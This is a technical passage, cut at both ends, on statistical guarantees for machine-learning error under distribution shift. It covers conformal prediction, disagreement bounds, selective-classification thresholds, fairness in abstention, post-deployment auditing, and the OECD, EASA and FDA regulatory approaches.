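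- If it is a label shift, meaning that the share of ill patients has changed but the test detects illness as well as before, the 8% who test positive are 80% of the ill. So 10% of patients are ill, and the model misses 2%.

Both calculations use the same data, and each is correct under its own assumption. Unlabelled data from more patients would not help to choose between them, but knowledge of the disease might. If the new clinic sees a less sick population and uses the same test, label shift is the more plausible assumption.

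### Labelling a random sample from the target

The simplest guarantee comes from labelling a random sample of the new data. If the model's error rate on n randomly chosen target inputs is ê, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error rate ≤ ê + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

With 25 errors among 500 labelled inputs and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 5% + 5.5% = 10.5% on the true error rate. With 2,000 labels and the same measured rate, the limit is about 7.7%. An exact binomial calculation gives a somewhat lower limit.

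This guarantee requires a random, correctly labelled sample that the developer did not use to train or select the model. It does not require the target to resemble the training data, or the labelling rule to have stayed the same. It applies only to the distribution from which the sample came, so if the hospital changes its scanner next month, somebody has to label a new sample.

A similarity score can reduce the number of labels needed to set a limit on the error rate. If errors are more common among inputs far from the training data, a developer can label a larger share of those inputs and weight the results to represent the whole batch. A good score makes the limit tighter, and with a suitable calculation the limit stays valid even if the score is useless.

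### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers, or an interval if the answer is a number, that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability. It works with any model but requires calibration data.

Suppose the goal is 90% and there are 99 calibration examples. The developer measures the model's absolute error on each one and takes the 90th smallest, say 4 cm. If the model predicts 20 cm for a new input, the interval is 16 to 24 cm.

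This works because the new example's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors. It has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest, and in those cases the interval contains the correct value. A poor model has larger calibration errors, so its intervals are wider, but they contain the correct value just as often.

The ranks are equally likely if we assume the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 99 old examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. Calibration data from one hospital and new patients from another generally are not, so the ordinary method gives no guarantee for OOD data.

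A developer can make the intervals wider for inputs farther from the training data. If past errors grow roughly in proportion to 1 + 2d, where d is the distance, the developer can divide each calibration error by 1 + 2d, find the 90th smallest result q, and use an interval of ±q(1 + 2d) for a new input. As long as the developer chose the formula without using the calibration data, the 90% guarantee still holds for exchangeable data, even if distance is unrelated to error.

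The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new inputs. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage a particular developer gets has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily be 86%.

### Weighting for covariate shift

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues extended the method to inputs from a different distribution. Their weighted version gives each calibration example a weight proportional to

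w(x) = p_T(x) / p_S(x)

which is how much more common its input is in the target than in the source. The new input also gets a weight.

Suppose a model estimates lengths from photographs, and 80 of the 100 calibration photographs show daylight scenes and 20 show night scenes. All the daylight errors are below 1 cm. The night errors are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20 cm. For 90% coverage, the ordinary method takes the 91st smallest error, which is 11 cm.

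In the new data, 60% of the photographs show night scenes. An interval of ±11 cm would contain the correct length for all the daylight scenes but only about half the night scenes, or just over 70% of all the photographs. The weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for night and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for daylight. The weighted method gives an interval of ±18 cm for a new night photograph and ±17 cm for a new daylight one. These intervals restore 90% coverage.

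Weighting makes the calibration data less informative. A common rule of thumb, also discussed in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024), estimates the effective number of examples as (Σw)²/Σw². Here that is 100²/200 = 50, so the 100 photographs are about as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. If a new input is very rare in the source, its weight can exceed 10% of the total, and the method then returns an unlimited interval. That is sensible for an input unlike anything in the calibration data, but it gives the user no information.

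The guarantee requires the labelling rule to stay the same and the developer to know w(x) exactly, an assumption that *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) also makes. Developers usually estimate this ratio by training a classifier to separate source from target inputs, and errors in the estimate weaken the guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a similar method for label shift, with weights based on how common each label is.

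*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that the target distribution must also be independent of the training data. This condition fails when a laboratory uses a trained model to choose which molecules to test next, because the new inputs then depend on what the model learned from the training data. Researchers have extended the weighted method to one round of such feedback.

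### Why the guarantee is not about one input

Coverage of 90% is an average over inputs. In the original mix of photographs, the ±11 cm interval covered every daylight scene but only about half the night scenes, so a user with a night photograph could not rely on 90% coverage.

Calibrating each group separately fixes this for groups that the developer defines in advance. The 20 night photographs alone give an interval of ±19 cm, and the 80 daylight photographs give one below 1 cm. The groups can also be bands of distance from the training data, so that the far band has its own guarantee. For 90% coverage, each band needs at least nine calibration examples, because with fewer the interval is unlimited.

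If inputs can vary continuously, nobody can extend this guarantee to every input without further assumptions. Around any new input there is a region so small that it almost certainly contains no calibration data. The correct answers in that region could be anything without changing the data the developer sees. An interval that was reliable in all those cases would have to include nearly every possible answer. An assumption such as a known L rules out most of the cases, but the guarantee then depends on L.

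A conformal set for classification can also mislead users when it contains only one label, because a 90% guarantee does not mean that single-label answers are right 90% of the time. If 20% of inputs get a single label and all the misses occur among them, half of those answers could be wrong while the overall miss rate stays at 10%.

### Bounds from disagreement between models

Disagreement between two models gives a lower limit on their average error, as shown earlier. Rosenfeld and Garg use disagreement to get an upper limit on one model's error. They train a second model, called a critic, to agree with the deployed model on source inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on target inputs. The critic uses the deployed model's features or class scores and needs no target labels.

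The disagreement discrepancy is how much more often the two models disagree on the target than on the source. If the correct labels took the critic's place, the discrepancy would be exactly the rise in the deployed model's error rate. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that this true rise is no larger than the discrepancy that the critic achieves. With probability at least 1 − δ, it follows that

target error ≤ ε̂_S + Δ̂ + √[(n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)]

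where ε̂_S is the measured source error, Δ̂ is the measured discrepancy, and n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples used to measure them. Suppose the source error is 5%, and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of the source and 22% of the target. With 5,000 examples of each and δ = 0.01, the limit is 5 + 20 + 4.8 = 29.8%.

The bound is much tighter than one based on the divergence of Ben-David and colleagues because it considers only disagreements with the deployed model, not those between every pair of models in the class. It also has no λ, but relies instead on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from sampling error, this assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. The probability 1 − δ accounts only for unrepresentative samples, not for the chance that the assumption is false.

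Their argument for the assumption is that the critic is trained to make the model fail, while the real labelling rule is not. If even that training doesn't produce a simple rule that fits the source and makes the model wrong on the target, the true rule probably doesn't do so either. This is plausible for ordinary shifts, but it fails in the example by Zhao and colleagues, where the mapped source and target inputs are identical. Every critic then has a discrepancy of zero, so a model that is perfect on the source gets an error limit near 0% when its true target error is 100%.

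Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image collections with known shifts and compared it with methods that only estimate the error. One of these, from Garg and colleagues, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source inputs below it equals the source error rate. The share of target inputs below the same threshold is then the estimate of the target error.

| Method | Average distance from the true error, ordinary training | True error within the stated figure, ordinary training | The same, for networks trained to hide the source |
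|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 2% |
| Confidence threshold | 6.7 points | 30% | 18% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 points | 99% | 75% |
| Critic on all features | 28.1 points | 100% | 100% |

An unbiased estimate would be too low about half the time, so the two confidence methods were clearly too optimistic. The critic on class scores was much more cautious but still gave useful limits, and its reliability dropped where the theory predicts. The critic on all features never failed in these tests, but its limits were 28 points too high on average, which will often be too loose for a decision.

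The result also depends on how well the critic learns to disagree, since a weak critic gives a limit that is too low. Training cannot maximise the number of disagreements directly, because a small change in the critic's parameters usually leaves the number unchanged. Developers therefore minimise a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss used by Rosenfeld and Garg can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data.

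That loss compares the critic's score for the deployed model's answer with the average of its scores for the other classes. If the deployed model answers "cat" and the critic's scores are 2 for cat, 3 for dog and −5 for truck, the critic disagrees, because dog has the highest score. But the average for dog and truck is −1, which is below 2, so the loss treats this as agreement. Marchant and colleagues propose −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic gives to "cat". This loss is low whenever p is low, however the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

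Marchant and colleagues' loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. However, when they set a small allowed probability of failure, the bounds failed more often than that with either loss. Rosenfeld and Garg had found no such excess, but they had left out networks trained to hide the source, which Marchant and colleagues included. A better critic fixes an error in the calculation, but it cannot make the assumption behind the bounds true.

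### Which assumptions unlabelled data can test

Because unlabelled data cannot reveal a changed labelling rule, they can test the assumptions behind these guarantees only in part or not at all:

| Guarantee | Main assumption | Can unlabelled data test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error at distance d is at most r + (K + L)d | The correct value changes by at most L per unit of distance | No |
| Target error is at most source error + ½ divergence + λ | λ is small | No; they can only estimate the divergence |
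| Target error is at most W times source error | Covariate shift, and no input is more than W times as common in the target | Partly; they can test W but not the labelling rule |
| Limit from labelled target data | The sample is random and the target has not changed since | Partly; they can reveal changed inputs but not a changed rule |
| Conformal prediction | Calibration and new examples are exchangeable | Partly; they can disprove this but not confirm it |
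| Weighted conformal prediction | Covariate shift with a known ratio w(x) | Partly; they can help to estimate w(x) but cannot test the rule |
| Disagreement bound | The true rise in error is no larger than the critic's discrepancy | No; the critic's training gives only a rough indication |

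## Setting a threshold and bounding the error of accepted inputs

If a labelled sample shows that a model makes too many errors on new data, a developer may still be able to use the model on part of that data. Usually, the system answers inputs whose similarity score is at or above a threshold and either refuses the rest or refers them to an expert or a slower method.

The acceptance rate and the accepted-input error measure how well a threshold works. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs that pass the threshold, and the accepted-input error is the error rate among those inputs. Many papers call these measures coverage and selective risk.

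Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs and refuses 500 of them:

| | Inputs | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9,500 | 1% | 95 |
| Refused | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 2.45% | 245 |

Refusal cuts the error rate from 2.45% to 1.0% among accepted inputs, but 95 of the 245 errors, or 39%, still reach users. Someone also has to handle 350 refused inputs that the model would have got right.

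A better detector of foreign data might not reduce the error rate on accepted inputs. Suppose the 500 refused inputs are exactly the foreign ones, so the score's AUROC for spotting foreign data is 1. The remaining 95 errors are all on familiar inputs, like the errors that a perfect detector missed in the tests by Guérin and colleagues. If the score is unrelated to error among familiar inputs, refusing another 1,900 of them removes about 19 errors and 1,881 correct answers, and the error rate on accepted inputs stays at 1.0%. To reduce it, the developer needs a better model, or a score that also ranks wrong answers below right ones within the familiar data.

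### The curve of error against acceptance

Each threshold gives one acceptance rate and one error rate on accepted inputs, and plotting these pairs gives the risk–coverage curve. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) measured several points on this curve for a network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs. The score was the probability the network gave to its top answer, but a developer can draw the same kind of curve for a similarity score. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the error rate among the images that each lower threshold adds.

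| Acceptance rate | Accepted-input error | Error among the added images |
|---|---|---|
| 78.6% | 0.9% | – |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 9% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 22% |
| 93.2% | 3.8% | 34% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 40% |
| 97.8% | 5.7% | 50% |

With no refusals, the network's error rate was about 6.5%. Reducing the error rate on accepted images to 0.9% required refusing 21% of all images, and the network would have been right on nearly three quarters of the images it refused.

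A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one. The system could then accept inputs without error up to an acceptance rate equal to the model's accuracy, which is 9,755 inputs in the example of 10,000. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study why real systems fall short of this ideal. Some inputs don't contain enough information to determine the answer, the model itself is limited, and the score may rank inputs badly. Small samples and distribution shift add to the gap.

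Rescaling a score, for example by converting it to percentiles, keeps the inputs in the same order, so the system accepts the same inputs at any given acceptance rate. Rabanser and Papernot found that improving accuracy at a given acceptance rate requires a score that orders the inputs differently, such as one based on richer features or several models.

Researchers often reduce the whole curve of accuracy against acceptance rate to one number, but a system normally runs at one threshold, so its acceptance rate and accepted-input error there matter more. The area under the curve favours models that were accurate to begin with. A model that is right 99% of the time and refuses at random gets 0.99, while a model that is right 80% of the time and has a score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets only 0.98. Subtracting the area from that of the best possible curve for a model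 of the same accuracy removes some of this advantage. AUROC measures only how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, so a higher AUROC does not always mean fewer errors among the accepted inputs. AUGRC, a measure from 2024, averages the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong across acceptance rates. That share is 0.95% at the threshold in the first example.

### Three ways to choose the threshold

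The easiest way to set a threshold is to use a percentile of the scores of familiar examples, which requires no labels. A threshold at the 5th percentile of held-out familiar scores will reject about 5% of new familiar inputs. It does not limit the error rate on accepted inputs, because a score that depends only on the inputs is the same for an accurate model and an inaccurate one. The SAGE thresholds that Schreyer and colleagues used do not limit error for the same reason.

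If the costs of reviews and errors can be estimated, they give a more useful threshold. As shown earlier, a group of inputs is worth refusing if its error rate is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. The threshold should therefore sit where the error rate among the inputs just above it equals that ratio. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the ratio is 10%. In the CIFAR-10 table, it is then worth raising the acceptance rate from 78.6% to 84.7%, because the model misclassifies only 9% of the added images. Raising it further to 89.7% is not worthwhile, because the model misclassifies 22% of the next group.

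The average error on accepted inputs can hide a much higher error among the last ones accepted. At an acceptance rate of 97.8%, the average error is 5.7%, well below 10%, but the model is wrong on half of the last images added.

Geifman and El-Yaniv start from a target error because costs are hard to state in many applications, such as deciding when a car's autopilot should hand control back to the driver. The simplest method picks the lowest threshold at which the error on calibration data is within the target, but this is unreliable. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, simulated it with 200 calibration examples and a target of 5%. The true error exceeded the target in 49 to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were.

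A measured error rate is below the true one about half the time. Searching for the lowest threshold that passes makes an underestimate more likely, because it favours thresholds at which the sample happened to contain few errors.

### A limit from labelled examples

To get a guarantee, a developer can fix the threshold, draw a random sample of accepted inputs and label them. With k errors among n inputs, the upper limit u on the accepted-input error is the solution of

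Σ C(n, j) uʲ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where the sum runs from j = 0 to k, C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j inputs from n, and δ is the allowed chance that the limit is wrong. The left side is the chance of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is u. The limit is therefore the rate at which a sample this good would have a chance of only δ.

With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − u)ⁿ = δ. For n = 300 and δ = 0.05, the limit u is about 1%. Three errors in 300 give a limit of about 2.6%, although the measured rate is 1%. Hoeffding's inequality, used in the previous section, is much looser when errors are rare. With no errors in 300, it gives a limit of 7.1%.

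A good model can easily fail such a test. Showing an error rate of at most 1% with 300 labels requires a sample with no errors. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% produces such a sample only 22% of the time.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labelled accepted cases a developer needs for an 80% chance of confirming a 10% limit on the error rate. When the developer wants separate limits for several groups, such as types of request or patient, the total chance of a wrong limit stays at 5%.

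| Groups | True error rate | Labelled accepted cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups raises the number of labeled cases needed per group only slowly, though the total grows quickly. A true error rate close to the limit raises the number needed far more. If the model barely meets the target, raising the threshold or improving the model will often take less work than labeling enough cases to prove that it does.

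### Trying many thresholds

The calculation above assumes that the developer chose the threshold before looking at the labels. If the developer uses the same labels to choose among 20 thresholds, one may pass by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of thresholds. With δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025, 300 accepted cases without an error support a limit of about 2% rather than 1%, and a limit of 1% requires about 600 such cases.

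Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this kind of guarantee to deep networks, although the idea of letting a classifier refuse uncertain cases dates from the 1950s. Their algorithm sorts m labelled examples by score and searches for a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. At each step it calculates the exact binomial limit on the error rate of the accepted examples, then makes the threshold more lenient if the limit is below the target and stricter if not. This takes about log₂ m steps, so with 5,000 examples they divide δ by only 13. In their proof they count only the thresholds that the search visits, but those depend partly on the labels, so it would be safer to count every threshold that the search could have visited.

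They claimed a top-5 error of at most 2% on ImageNet with 99.9% confidence, while accepting almost 60% of the images. A top-5 error occurs when the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. The measured error on separate test images was 1.9%. However, putting the published counts into their formula, with the correction, gives a limit of about 2.3%. For the first row of the CIFAR-10 table, they report a limit of 0.99%, but the same check gives about 1.5%. The method remains useful, but these two published limits are tighter than the formula supports.

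Priye and colleagues avoid dividing δ by the number of thresholds. The developer orders the thresholds in advance from strict to lenient, tests them in turn and stops at the first failure. The last threshold to pass can have too high a true error rate only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test. The probability of that is at most δ, however many thresholds are on the list.

A correction cannot make up for a score that ranks errors badly. Zhou and Wang tried to detect faulty machines from sound using four scores, including nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis distances, which had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65. When the error rate on accepted inputs was limited to 10% or 20%, the exact binomial method rejected almost every input. The uncorrected method accepted a few more but exceeded the limit in 20 to 68% of trials.

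### When the population changes

Like any limit estimated from a labelled sample, the limit on the error of accepted inputs is no longer guaranteed to hold if the population changes, even if every new input still scores above the threshold. It also applies only to the combination of model, score and threshold for which it was calculated.

Zhou and Wang measured how much this matters by splitting the same simulated data in two ways. When they mixed six groups at random between the calibration and test data, the exact method exceeded its error limit in at most 1% of trials. When they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, it exceeded the limit in 11 to 30% of trials, more than the 10% that δ allowed. In the machine-sound data, nearly all the failures came from valves. With a nearest-neighbour score and a limit of 40%, the method failed in 63% of the trials where valves were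 in the test data but not the calibration data, and in none of the others.

They also tried setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. This reduced failures in the simulation to between 0 and 7%, but at a limit of 10% the acceptance rate fell from 62% to 2%. The method still gives no guarantee for a group that was absent from the calibration data.

Priye and colleagues tested a model that sorts user requests by what the user wants. They aimed for a 10% error rate on accepted inputs, but when 30% of the requests were of kinds the model could not handle, the error rose to about 25%. Reweighting the calibration data with the correct proportions, which a developer would have to know beforehand, lowered the error to 6.5%, but only 45.5% of requests were accepted.

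*Certify or Refuse* (2026) combines a limit on error with a minimum acceptance rate under covariate shift. A limit on error alone cannot show that a system is useful, because a system that refuses every input makes no errors. The method requires a known limit on how much more common any input can become under the shift.

### Who gets refused

A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate in a small group. If the refusal rate is 4% for 95% of patients and 24% for the other 5%, the overall rate is 5%. Refusing inputs that are far from the training data could easily produce this pattern, because people from a group with few training examples tend to be farther from their nearest neighbours in the data. Those who are refused may wait longer for an answer, even when the model would have been right.

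*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) and *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) warn that refusing uncertain cases can disadvantage small or under-represented groups. But most of the measurements use scores based on the model's confidence, so they are only indirect evidence about similarity scores.

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, scored images by the gap between a model's two highest class scores and set a single threshold to accept about 80% of them. The images came from Waterbirds, a collection that places birds on land or water backgrounds. Across three models, the combination of bird type and background accepted least often had an acceptance rate 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate.

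Using the highest class score alone narrowed the difference to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error on accepted inputs by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second collection, NICO++, the same change raised the error by about 4 points and evened out acceptance much less. Refusing inputs at random would also treat all groups equally, so Sahoo and colleagues compared each score with the original score plus random noise. For one of the three models on NICO++, adding some amount of noise to the original score gave results at least as even and accurate as the alternative score.

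Refusing more inputs may improve accuracy on the accepted ones less for some groups than for others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested confidence thresholds on five datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the system refused more inputs. In a task on sentence pairs, lowering the acceptance rate from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a task on hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell, because the model was often most confident when it was wrong about that group.

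Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, found that detectors flagged unfamiliar images of darker skin more readily than those of lighter skin, probably because the training data contained few images of dark skin. All those images really were unfamiliar, so the result does not show that the detectors would also wrongly reject familiar images of darker skin more often, but that is worth checking.

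Such checks often have too little data. *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2021) compares detection across skin types, but has only 28 familiar and 18 unfamiliar cases for the two darkest types combined. One more refusal among the 28 familiar cases raises their measured refusal rate by 3.6 percentage points.

Refusal rates are sometimes similar across groups, and a difference may have a reasonable cause. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) examines models that predict whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. Refusal rates were 19 to 22% for all gender groups, but 22 to 29% for older pupils and 15 to 18% for younger ones. Refusals are probably more common for older pupils because they get harder questions, which make the predictions less certain.

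A developer should use valid inputs to measure both the refusal rate and the error on accepted inputs for each group. If the system refuses many inputs from a group but the model would have been right on most of them, the threshold is too strict for that group or the score predicts the model's errors on that group poorly. Separate thresholds can help, but bounding the error separately for each group requires enough labels from each one. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that such bounds become uninformative when a group has few examples.

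Improving the model for the group where it is least accurate may work better than adjusting the threshold. Jones and colleagues also tested models trained to have similar accuracy in every group when they refused no cases. Letting these models refuse uncertain cases raised accuracy in every group, but training them required knowing each example's group.

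## Using the score in deployment and regulation

A similarity score can be useful before the developer has set a threshold or released the system. The developer collects unlabelled inputs from the place where people will use the model and measures how far they lie from the training data. If 30% of them lie farther away than almost all the held-out familiar examples, the ordinary test covers only about 70% of the inputs the model is likely to receive, and the developer can look for more labelled cases like the distant ones.

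### Planning tests and stating the intended range

Before release, the developer should also write down the conditions in which people are meant to use the model. For a system that guides aircraft to a runway, these might include the time of day, the weather and the type of runway. Separate limits on each condition are easy to check, but they miss unusual combinations. The training data may contain landings at night and landings on wet runways, but no landing on a wet runway at night.

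Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether such a combination should count as OOD if the model handles it well. The combination is unusual, but only labelled cases can show whether the model gets it wrong. Valentin proposes withholding randomly chosen combinations from training and then measuring the model's performance on them.

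Nobody can test every combination of conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but only 405 pairs of levels from different conditions. Each test case covers 45 of those pairs, so a few dozen well-chosen cases can cover them all. Those cases are enough to find a pair that always causes failure, but far too few to measure an error rate.

### Referring unusual inputs

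In use, the system sends inputs that score below the threshold to a person or a simpler method. The developer has to check that the alternative does better on those inputs. A doctor who has rarely seen a certain kind of scan, for example, may do no better on it than the model. In the study of extreme heat by Marey and colleagues, simple interpolation beat the network beyond a distance of about 0.8, so switching methods there would have been justified.

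Doctors also need time to review the scans that the model refers to them. Suppose a hospital processes 10,000 scans a month and refers 5% of them, which gives its doctors 500 to review. If a new scanner raises the share to 30%, they will have 3,000 to review, and the hospital will be tempted to lower the threshold to clear the queue. But if it had calculated a limit on the error among accepted scans using the old threshold, that limit would no longer apply. It is better to decide in advance whether to add staff, accept delays or stop using the model on the new scanner.

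Reviewers may also rely too much on the model. In a paper for other aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that people may trust a system's outputs too much or too little, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. One precaution is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's. This also gives better labels, because reviewers who see the model's answer first may agree with it too readily, which makes the measured error too low.

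Showing reviewers the nearest training examples can help them understand a warning. But the hospital then has to store training data wherever it computes the score, which creates the same kind of privacy risk as in SAGE.

### Why audits must include accepted inputs

Reviews of refused inputs produce labels with no extra labelling work, but a team that monitors the system with those labels alone will miss the errors that reach users. The earlier system accepts 9,500 of 10,000 inputs and gets 95 of them wrong. It refuses the other 500, on which the model would have made 150 errors. A team that checks only the refused inputs will find the 150 errors that the filter had already caught and none of the 95 among the accepted inputs.

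The team would also miss a serious drop in accuracy. Suppose a new labelling rule raises the error rate among accepted inputs from 1% to 5%, so that 475 errors reach users. The inputs and their scores are the same as before, and the model may do no worse on the refused inputs. But if the team checked a random sample of 300 accepted inputs, it should expect to find about 15 errors instead of 3.

The sample must be random. Checking only the accepted inputs with the lowest scores would probably find more errors per label, but it would miss errors close to the training data, such as SAGE's imposters and activity cliffs. User complaints are not a substitute, because a patient who is wrongly told that a mole is harmless may not discover the mistake for a year.

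A team can still check a larger share of the refused inputs, as long as it weights the results. Suppose it labels 300 accepted inputs and finds 3 errors, and labels 100 refused inputs and finds that the model was wrong on 30. Simply pooling the labels gives an error rate of 33/400, or 8.25%. Weighting each group by its true size gives

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%

which is the model's actual error rate over all inputs.

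The team should decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation. With 100 random accepted inputs a month, the choice makes a large difference:

| Alarm | Chance of an alarm in a month if the error rate is 5% | False alarms if it is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors | 88% | about one a year |
| 5 or more errors | 56% | about one in 24 years |

Even the stricter alarm would detect an error rate of 5% within three months 92% of the time.

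When labels arrive late, as with loan defaults, a bank's latest measured error rate describes loans it made long ago. While it waits for newer labels, the bank can watch for changes in the inputs.

### Deciding when to retest

The share of inputs that fall below the similarity threshold is an easy warning sign to track because it requires no labels. But with 10,000 inputs a day, a statistical test will detect a rise from 5% to 5.6%, which may be harmless. If the developer has measured accuracy within ranges of distance from the training data, a drop in the accuracy estimated from the current mix of distances is a better warning sign.

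The share of refused inputs should always be compared with the share in the period when the developer tested the model. If it rises by 0.2 percentage points a week, each week looks much like the one before, but after a year the share has gone from 5% to more than 15%.

Either signal is a reason to collect labels, but neither its presence nor its absence shows whether the model is still accurate. The newly labelled data should include a random sample for measuring error. If the developer also wants to retrain the model, a second sample can concentrate on common kinds of inputs far from the training data. Choosing only the most extreme cases can work badly, as it did when Marey and colleagues selected samples to move the centre of their training data.

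The developer should add newly labelled cases to the reference data only after the model has trained on them. Otherwise, similar inputs will get higher similarity scores even though the model will still make the same mistakes on them.

### Chemicals: the OECD's domain of applicability

Chemical regulators use (quantitative) structure–activity relationship models, or (Q)SAR models, to predict a property such as toxicity from a substance's structure. In 2004, a committee of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, agreed on five principles for judging these models. The third is that a model should have a defined domain of applicability, meaning the range of chemical structures and predicted values for which it "makes predictions with a given reliability".

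The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) adds checks on individual predictions, because even a valid model can produce an unacceptable prediction. The assessor checks that the input is correct, that the substance lies within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable, and that it answers the regulatory question. If a model predicts a solubility of 0.09 mg/L with high uncertainty and the legal limit is 0.10 mg/L, the prediction cannot establish whether the solubility is below the limit, even if the substance closely resembles the training data.

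An assessor should normally not consider a prediction further if the substance is clearly outside the domain, though there are exceptions, such as when nobody can test the substance and a number is still needed. Being inside the domain is not enough for acceptance, because reliability is a separate check in the framework. As part of that check, the assessor looks at how well the model predicts similar substances with known values, preferably ones that were not in its training data. Good results on these can support a prediction even if the substance being assessed is formally outside the domain.

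The framework also warns that molecular similarity indices may not be enough to define similarity, since a fragment that matters for one property may be irrelevant to another. It adds that when a model searches for fragments known to cause harm and finds none, the substance may be harmless, or it may contain a harmful fragment that the model doesn't cover.

The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* sets no numerical thresholds, partly because scientists have not agreed on any. It also acknowledges the trade-off between performance and range, since developers can usually improve a model's measured performance by narrowing its domain. The second edition (2024) adds a format for reporting results that combine several predictions.

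In its answers to questions about the framework, ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, describes a case where only one of two predictions counts because the other is unreliable and outside the domain. COM, the UK's advisory committee on mutagenicity, generally combines model predictions with experimental data in its guidance on damage to genes. In this field, then, low similarity is a reason to doubt a prediction, and high similarity is supporting evidence for it.

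### Aviation: EASA's operating range

EASA is still developing its texts on machine learning. Issue 02 of the EASA Concept Paper (2024) describes itself as a first set of usable objectives rather than definitive guidance. EASA (2026) published a proposed third issue in June and took comments until 12 August. In a separate proposal from November 2025, EASA set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply those specifications to particular areas of aviation.

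The central idea is the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which the machine-learning part of a system is designed to work. EASA expects evidence that the system performs safely and reliably within its declared ODD, including evidence that the data represent it. *Verifiable ODD Coverage in AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls rigorously defining and verifying the ODD a critical requirement of the agency's guidance. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that the guidance offers limited help in turning assumptions about operations into requirements for the data and the network.

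A similarity score can help find gaps in the training data, but being close to the training data is different from being inside the operational design domain (ODD). A wet night landing may be inside the ODD even though the training data contain nothing like it, and a landing at an airport excluded from the ODD may look almost identical to thousands of training images.

Issue 02 also asks applicants for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. As shown earlier, a similarity score alone cannot provide such a bound, and any bound can stop holding when conditions change. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect data drift and falling performance after deployment.

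Engineers have flight-tested a monitor for small aircraft that combines out-of-distribution (OOD) detection with several checks on operating conditions. A warning from such a monitor can trigger a switch to a simpler system, but the absence of a warning does not prove that the network's output is correct.

### Medical devices: the FDA on monitoring

In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends that manufacturers test AI-enabled devices on data that represent the intended patients. It also encourages plans for monitoring performance after release, because changes in patients, equipment or clinical practice can make a device less accurate. Such a plan describes how the manufacturer will collect data, identify changes in performance, correct problems and inform users.

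A similarity score could show that a hospital's patients have started to differ from those in the training data. The manufacturer still needs correct diagnoses for a sample of the hospital's patients to learn whether the model's performance has changed. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public for practical ways to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including ways to detect drift.

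Retraining may also require permission. Under separate FDA guidance, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes to the model and the tests for those changes. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without a new submission each time. A rise in distance from the training data could prompt such an update, but the update would still have to pass the plan's tests.

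### The EU AI Act

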